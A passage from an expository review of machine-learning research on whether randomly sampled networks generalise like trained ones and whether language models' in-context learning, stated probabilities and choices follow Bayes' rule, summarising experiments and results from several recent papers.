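The second step steers the search away from pairs with high estimated counts. If the estimates were correct, the search would visit every pair equally often. Suppose that 1,000 times as many settings have a test accuracy of 70% as have an accuracy of 80%. At first the search spends nearly all its time at 70%, and each visit raises the estimate for 70%. Once that estimate is about 1,000 times the one for 80%, the visits even out, and the ratio of the estimates gives the ratio of the counts. Smaller values of f then refine the result, and the run ends when log f has fallen from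 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

The calculation is slow because every step tests the network on 10,000 images. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six searches in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. They counted only networks that made at most five training errors and had test accuracies within a range about ten points wide around the peak. The longest run took 645 hours.

Earlier studies applied versions of the method to networks with continuous weights, and their results favoured the volume hypothesis. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied small networks that learn from 40 points to separate two interlocking spirals. At the same training loss, test accuracy averaged 83% to 87% over all weight settings, but 71% to 78% over networks trained with Adam.

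Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to four kinds of task. A convolutional network with 362 weights, trained on 250 handwritten digits, reached 68% accuracy with SGD, compared with about 76% for typical weights with the same training loss. As a check, they let this network's weights move randomly at a low temperature, and its accuracy slowly approached 76%. Typical weights also did better than SGD at predicting house prices, and slightly better or equally well at predicting a property of polymers. The advantage shrank as networks became wider. In a regression task on spirals, where the comparison was with Adam, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000 units. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports a larger advantage in networks that grok, where gradient training can trap the weights in minima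 that generalise badly.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains why Peleg and Hein found SGD well ahead of random sampling while Yang and colleagues found it behind. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Their base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862.

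They trained the same networks with a method that adapts gradient training to binary weights, using either all the images at every step (gradient descent) or small batches (SGD). The table shows the trained networks' test accuracy minus that of the random ones, in percentage points.

| Images and network | Gradient descent: 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD: 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
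| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

In all twelve comparisons, the trained networks' lead in accuracy over the randomly sampled ones is much smaller with 300 training images than with 30. The pattern is less clear from 300 to 600 images, where four of the leads grow, though by no more than the typical spread in the trained networks' accuracy. With 600 images, the trained networks are still ahead by at least 5.4 points in every comparison. Training on all the images at each step usually worked better than training on batches, so batch noise can't be the main source of the lead.

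A gap in percentage points can also shrink because both methods are approaching 100%. On MNIST with the base network, the random networks' accuracy rises from 28.5% to 75.0% as the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, while the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent rises from 58.7% to 88.5%. The random networks therefore make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. By this measure, more data helps random sampling catch up on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST.

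Differences in the amount of data don't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree either. Typical weights beat SGD by about eight percentage points in Yang and colleagues' experiment with 250 digits, and beat trained networks on spirals with only 40 data points. With 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found trained networks ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 percentage points. Network size may matter more, since one digit network had 362 weights and the others had at least 75,000. The studies also used different standards of fit. One compared networks with equal training loss, while the other required only correct labels.

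Theory does give a reason to expect random fitting networks to improve with data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn evenly from all those that fit n examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could produce the correct answers. The large network can imitate the small one in a great many ways, because most of its surplus weights can vary without much effect, so these imitations fill a large volume. Apart from constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new case is then at most about

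wdWD / n

For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 and a small one of width 10 and depth 3, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million weights. Earlier proofs by Buzaglo and colleagues required weights from a finite list of values, but this proof allows continuous weights.

The theorem also allows some wrong labels, but m wrong labels raise the bound by about Wdm/n. In this example, the bound would be useless if one label in 3,000 were wrong. The theorem does not show whether gradient descent would do better.

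### From small networks to large ones

These experiments are good evidence that a network's design accounts for much of its ability to generalise. A random binary network that happens to fit 600 digits classifies about 75% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The optimiser's contribution is much harder to extrapolate. The direct counts involve networks of up to about a million weights and no more than 2,500 training examples. They cover only three sizes of training set, which is too few to tell whether the remaining gap would vanish or level off with far more data.

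Large models are wider and trained on more data, and these two differences may have opposite effects on the gap between trained and randomly sampled networks. More data seems to narrow the gap. Peleg and Hein, Alexander and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues found that greater width favoured training over random sampling, but Pakman and colleagues found that width had no clear effect on the gap. The Pakman group says it aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

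Guess and check with an all-or-nothing likelihood would not work for a language model. Most passages of text have several reasonable continuations, so no setting of the weights predicts every token correctly, and the likelihood would be zero for every network. Researchers would have to compare networks with the same training loss, but nobody has a way to sample such networks at the scale of a language model without starting from a trained one.

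Randomly sampled and trained networks could differ in other ways even if they had equal test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion (2026)* compares the two on modular arithmetic, the task used to study grokking. After both kinds of network had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled ones still answered about 95% of the original test questions correctly, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%. So we can't assume that a large model will behave in unfamiliar conditions like a typical network with the same training loss.

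## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

According to the Bayesian description of in-context learning, a language model with fixed weights predicts text as if it started with a prior over possible sources of the text and updated that prior on the prompt. Tests of this description have produced different results, largely because they measure different things.

A model's token probabilities are those it assigns to each possible next token. Its stated probabilities are those it writes out, such as "70% likely". Its internal representations are the values of its units partway through the computation, from which researchers may be able to decode an estimate. Its choices are the actions it selects, such as which bet to take. These four can disagree. For example, a model might give heads a probability of 0.575 as the next token, write "50%" when asked for the chance of heads, and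 then bet on tails.

### Why training might produce Bayesian forecasts

Xie and colleagues introduced the Bayesian account of in-context learning in 2021. They proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in its prompt and uses it to make predictions. One reason to expect this is that pretraining minimises log loss.

Suppose someone generates millions of training sequences by picking one of the three coins with equal probability, tossing it many times, and never recording which coin it was. Of the sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, 57.5% continue with heads. Forecasting 0.575 at that point minimizes a model's expected loss, while forecasting 0.65 raises it by 0.012. The best forecast is therefore the one a Bayesian learner would calculate, even though nobody told the model about coins or priors.

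In general, a forecaster minimises its expected log loss by reporting the true probabilities. Let p(y | c) be the true probability that token y follows context c in the training data. If each sequence comes from a hidden task θ, and the observations are independent given the task, then

p(y | c) = Σ_θ p(y | θ) p(θ | c)

This is the Bayesian predictive distribution. Its prior is the mix of tasks in the training data.

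*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states this as a theorem about unlimited data. The theorem identifies the best forecaster, but it doesn't show that a particular network can represent that forecaster or that training will find it. With finite data, the model can't rely on counting what followed each context. Fifty coin tosses have about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so nearly every prompt of that length is new, and the model has to generalise from other prompts.

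A model's forecasts can also be wrong when its training data differ from the user's situation. If the fair coin had been twice as common as each of the others in training, the best forecast after heads, heads, tails would have been 0.554. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the wrong forecast to a user whose three coins were equally likely, unless the prompt said they were and the model took that into account. The theorem does not cover contexts that never occur in training, because they don't contribute to the log loss. It also applies less directly to finished assistants, since later stages of training use other objectives.

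### Small transformers with known posteriors

Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they could calculate it exactly, and measured the transformers' token probabilities.

In the first task, a hidden rule pairs each number from 1 to 20 with a number from the same range, and no two numbers share a partner. The network receives some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new number. After 12 pairs, eight possible partners remain, and the correct forecast gives each a probability of 1/8. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, and every training sequence uses a new one, so the network cannot memorise them.

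The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state the observer never sees. At each step, the process moves between five states according to one table of probabilities and emits one of five symbols according to another. Each sequence begins with a new pair of tables. The network must combine these tables correctly with the symbols as they arrive to update its forecasts, but it doesn't have to learn the tables from the symbols.

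Agarwal and colleagues measured the entropy of each forecast, which is the average log loss it would have if its probabilities were correct, and compared it with the entropy of the exact Bayesian forecast. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on the pairing task, and one with 2.68 million had an error of 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task. A forecast can have the right entropy and still be wrong, for instance if ten partners remain and it spreads its probability evenly over the ten already taken. A direct comparison of the distributions ruled out such errors, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.0008 on new numbers in the pairing task and 0.0001 in the hidden-state task.

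They also trained other kinds of network. The table gives the entropy errors in bits from this comparison.

| Network | Pairing task | Hidden-state task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Mamba and the LSTM both process a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, but only Mamba can flexibly adjust how it updates the summary based on the content. The LSTM succeeded on the first task, which requires only a record of the partners already taken, but failed on the second. The feed-forward network received the whole context at once and had about as many parameters as the transformers, but failed on both tasks. All four networks trained on the same log loss, so the theorem alone can't explain which of them become Bayesian.

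The transformer in this comparison was about 650 times less accurate on the hidden-state task than the best one, although the two were almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues describe the better network as optimised for the task. It had trained on sequences of 20 steps, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. These errors are still small and grew smoothly, which suggests that the network had learned a rule it could apply repeatedly.

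Agarwal and colleagues propose that the transformers work in three stages. Attention compares a query from one position with keys from others and draws information from the positions that match. In the first layer, the keys for different tokens point in nearly independent directions, which keeps the hypotheses separate. In the middle layers, attention increasingly concentrates on the hypotheses that fit the evidence. In the last layers, the internal values spread out along a curve ordered by uncertainty, so the network can distinguish a posterior over two hypotheses from one over three.

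Removing any single layer raised the error on the pairing task more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. In the hidden-state task, a network without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 steps but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50. These experiments show that the parts matter, but they are weaker evidence that each part has the specific function proposed in the theory.

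### Exchangeable data and the martingale property

Large language models learn from text whose sources nobody can list, so a test of whether they follow Bayes' rule can't rely on knowing their prior. One solution is to test for a property that Bayesian updating has under any prior.

A forecaster treats observations as exchangeable if it gives every ordering of them the same probability. The three-coin learner, for example, gives probability 0.104 to each ordering of two heads and a tail. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that, under mild conditions, a forecaster that treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable predicts as if it had a prior over coins that each have a fixed chance of heads.

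Exchangeability implies the martingale property: the forecast for the next observation must equal the average of the forecasts that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities. After heads, heads, tails, the three-coin learner forecasts 0.575. Another head would raise the forecast to 0.630, and another tail would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average is

0.575 × 0.630 + 0.425 × 0.5 = 0.575

A forecaster who would move to 0.65 after a head and 0.55 after a tail fails the test, because those average 0.61.

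A language model can generate extra coin tosses, so researchers can check whether its forecasts drift when it conditions on its own output. This output contains no new evidence about the coin, so the forecasts should stay the same on average. This holds for every prior over coins, so a different choice of prior can't explain a failure.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a forecaster who always says 0.5 also passes. The test also applies only to learners for whom order is irrelevant. Someone who suspects that a coin is wearing down in a way that favours heads could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail, because they would forecast a higher chance of heads for later tosses. A failed test therefore rules out Bayesian updating over coins with fixed chances, but the learner may still be following Bayes' rule over other kinds of hypotheses.

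### The 2024 tests

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all since overtaken by newer models. To show why the result matters in practice, they imagine a company that is testing a headache drug on 100 patients and has results for 50. The company asks a language model to generate results for the other 50, many times over, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, so it shouldn't matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, but it does if the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients.

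In the main experiment, each model saw 50 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and then generated either 25 or 100 more. Falck and colleagues compared statistics of these continuations with the range that a Bayesian learner would produce. Most models stayed within the range when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

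A second check tested how uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a Bayesian learner, the spread of plausible values for the coin's chance of heads falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. The spread fell more slowly than this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their discussion shows why the long continuations are less decisive than they look. If a model has even a 1% chance per toss of switching to some other kind of text, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. They also suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coins because of instruction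 tuning, a later stage of training that the argument from log loss doesn't cover.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but object to treating this as a yes-or-no matter. They propose measuring how much the violations increase log loss. If the data follow the Bayesian learner's probabilities, the model's expected extra loss is the sum, over all predictions, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the model's.

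They then separate out the part that comes from order. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over the possible orders. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative. It is the price of using one arbitrary order instead of averaging over them.

For example, suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.675 when the tail comes first and 0.475 when it comes last, and the two orders are equally common. The average is 0.575, which is exactly right, so the first term on the right is zero. J is about 0.021 nats, or 0.03 bits per forecast, which is a small loss for an easily noticed swing of 20 percentage points.

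The extra loss was often small on real models. After 256 observations of a two-symbol sequence, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. To rule out infinite losses, Chlon and colleagues mixed the model's token probabilities with a 1% share of a forecast that gives each symbol equal probability before scoring them.

But after 256 observations, almost any sensible method gives a good forecast. A better test uses few examples, where Bayesian learners differ from a forecaster who simply reports the observed frequencies and so gives heads a probability of 1 after a single head. With four examples of a two-symbol sequence, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency by 0.134 bits. With four symbols, it was closer by 0.76 bits. These comparisons averaged the model's forecasts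 over several orders, so they overstate how closely the model would match the Bayesian forecast on a single prompt.

The models were about equally close to another simple rule, which adds one to each symbol's count before calculating frequencies. That rule is itself Bayesian, with a prior spread evenly over all possible symbol probabilities. The experiment supports the view that the models smooth their estimates as a Bayesian would, but it doesn't identify a particular prior.

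The models did much worse when they had to continue a list of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line. With four pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were not close to the Bayesian ones (0.77 bits away), but they were even further from those of a fitted line that ignores uncertainty about its slope (1.43 bits). With 100 pairs, the gap to the Bayesian forecasts shrank to 0.13 bits.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. Small transformers they trained on coin tosses without this signal gave the same forecast for every order, to within rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, though it made the forecasts slightly worse. Order carries information in language, however, and the same change raised the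 loss from 0.12 to 0.66 on a task in which the first example was more relevant.

Chlon and colleagues also examined internal representations using linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values fitted to predict some quantity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes recovered almost perfectly how many times each symbol had appeared so far. When the researchers copied the relevant pattern of activity from one prompt into another, the token forecast moved 85% to 88% of the way towards the forecast for the first prompt, while random patterns had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to store and use the counts that a Bayesian would need.

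Order effects increase log loss much more for some tasks and models than for others. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.002. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging over their order reduced log loss by 0.104 per token for the same model and by 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B.

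This reply works for single forecasts, where log loss is a reasonable measure of the error. It doesn't work for the drug trial, because the company uses long runs of the model's own output. Small errors can accumulate in those runs, and a low average loss on real data doesn't limit how far the runs will drift.

### Repeated answers to one question

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property in question answering, a more common use of language models than continuing lists of coin tosses. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in the prompt, and computed the token probability of every option at each step.

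The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to the early samples of a Markov chain, which statisticians discard. They found that they could shorten it either by starting the prompt with a few answers that the model had given independently or by fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts match its later ones.

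Probabilities that have settled can still be poor. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its repeated answers with no independent answers in the prompt to start from. With five independent answers in the prompt, its accuracy returned to 78%, but its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for direct questions. Adding fine-tuning reduced this error to 0.067, although the effect of fine-tuning on calibration varied between sets of questions.

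Stability is also easier to achieve than Bayesian learning. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, picks an answer, and then repeats that answer forever. Its forecast for A becomes 1 if it picked A and 0 otherwise, so the average forecast is still 0.7 and the model passes the test. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for a Bayesian interpretation, and they note that requiring only that the average settle is weaker still.

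### Probabilities that models write out

An assistant that helps with research may have to state its beliefs as probabilities and revise them as results come in. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) studied these stated probabilities, first testing whether they were consistent. They asked models about future events and looked for sets of answers that would allow a Dutch book. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%.

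When the related questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. When the questions came in a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The models can apparently keep their answers consistent when the earlier ones are in their context, but separate chats have no shared record of beliefs.

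Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. The first was Twenty Questions, with 40 possible animals. The exact probability that an otter "swims" isn't known, so they compared each model's beliefs with those that Bayes' rule implied from its own answers about each animal. The second game, ProteinWorld, has an exact solution. The prompt describes eight invented protein classes and six possible experiments, and gives the prior and the probability of every result. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and writes out its posterior.

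All five models tested updated badly when they did not reason, that is, write out intermediate steps before answering. Their bad updating also led them to choose worse experiments. By the end of either game, the models assigned the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than did a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

Reasoning changed the result. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the three models that could reason came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes, and the models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

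A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, it reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its posteriors and choices became almost as good as the Bayesian agent's.

These results are good evidence that a model can do Bayesian calculations when given them as a task. They don't show that the token probabilities behind in-context learning follow Bayes' rule. If anything, the failures when models answer without reasoning suggest that a single pass through the network is often not enough for the calculation, even when the prompt contains every number required.

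Psychologists have also compared the probabilities models state with how the models judge people's reasoning. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments first run on people with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

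Both models updated in the right direction and by nearly the right amount. In at least 99% of trials they estimated that no nurses perform surgery, so their updated probability that the surgeon is the doctor should have been 100%. Their answers were sometimes lower, and the order of the questions affected them. Claude always answered 100% when it had estimated the surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95% when it had not.

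In the main experiment, each model first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. It then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that a Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The median rating was 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 or 4 for the human participants. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of statistical reasoning.

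The charge is only partly right. If no nurse performs surgery, which was the models' answer in the first experiment, then both the man and the woman are certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong by Bayes' rule. A low accuracy rating is therefore consistent with the models' own figures. The ratings for fairness and justness are moral judgments, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

### From beliefs to actions

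*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B update their beliefs and act on them in games. In each round of the simplest game, a model and its opponent each choose A or B, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The model has to infer the opponent's fixed strategy, such as choosing A 70% of the time. The other two games were The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one player who doesn't know a secret word, and a card game based on poker.

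Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes to decode estimates of the hidden facts from the models' internal representations, and also asked the models to state their estimates. The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which they used a cruder decoding method. They describe the decoded estimates as internal beliefs, but they trained the probes to predict the correct answers, so a probe's accuracy shows that the information is present without showing that the model uses it.

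Sobotka and colleagues used the log-odds form of Bayes' rule to assess updating. If one type of opponent chooses A 70% of the time and another type does so 30% of the time, the log-odds of the first type should rise by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, each time the opponent chooses A. The researchers calculated the correlation between the required changes and the actual ones.

In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs tracked the required changes much better than the stated beliefs did, and the changes were about the right size. But the correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the simple game and by turn 3 of the other two. The changes also became too small, so the models under-reacted to late evidence. Some of this may come from the measurement, at least for stated beliefs, because a model that has already written "99%" can't move much further in round numbers.

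Llama 3.1 retained some information about early events. In round 15 of the simple game, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode from the model, and those in the middle were the hardest. The models also had trouble combining steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent with different strategies, the probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had a separate strategy for each of two kinds of round.

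The models made worse choices than their beliefs supported. In about 95% of the simple games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1, acting on that belief would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over random play, while the model's own play achieved only about a third. Its stated beliefs would also have supported better choices.

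In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the models' internal representations towards a different opponent strategy. In the simple game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt had a much stronger effect on the choices but didn't reliably raise the payoffs. The prompt in the simple game asked for a single letter with no explanation, so these results don't show how the models would play if they could work through the payoffs first, as the models in ProteinWorld could work through the probabilities.

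### Training on Bayesian answers

If ordinary training leaves these gaps, engineers can try training on the behaviour they want. Qiu and colleagues did this in 2026 with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model receives three flight options that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then told which one the user prefers. The user's tastes stay the same across rounds, so each of the user's choices is evidence about them.

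Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, which keeps a posterior over the user's tastes and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The assistant has no evidence in the first round, so its recommendations are often wrong. But they depend only on what the assistant has seen, whereas the user's true choices also depend on tastes it could not yet have inferred.

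*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions of Gemma 2 9B in detail.

| Measure | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same recommendation as the exact assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Divergence of decoded beliefs from the exact ones before the last round | 0.25 | 0.40 |
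| Responds correctly to a planted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement with the exact assistant if the correct formula is applied to the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The first row measures how often each model's choices agreed with the assistant's. The original model agreed about one time in three, which is the rate expected by chance, so both kinds of fine-tuning helped. The measure favours the first version because it was trained to imitate the assistant. By the argument from hidden tasks, training on true choices by log loss should also lead to a Bayesian forecast of what the user will choose, given unlimited data. The gap between the two versions is therefore evidence about what limited fine-tuning achieves, and a less noisy target seems to help.

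The token probabilities also differed. When the first version made a mistake, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The other version gave them 48% and 26%. Both versions made more mistakes when the flights were hard for the assistant to rank, as an approximate Bayesian would. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

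The second row concerns internal representations, and the third shows whether the model uses them. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the network's average activity for users with a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended it into the network's activity during another conversation. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on true choices scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it barely responded to the inserted belief, although probes could decode beliefs from it.

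For the last row, Tsvilodub and colleagues applied the assistant's own formula to each model's decoded beliefs. Doing so improved the first version by only two percentage points, so most of its remaining errors come from imperfect beliefs. It improved the second version by nine points, so that version had useful information that it didn't turn into good recommendations. Transferring belief patterns from the first version to the second raised the second's score on planted beliefs from 52% to 61%, still well below the 77% that the first version reached with its own patterns.

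Even the better version doesn't seem to update one round at a time. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted its attention so it could pass only a running summary from each round to the next, and its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather the evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68%. The model appears to rely more on using the whole conversation than on turning each posterior into the next prior.
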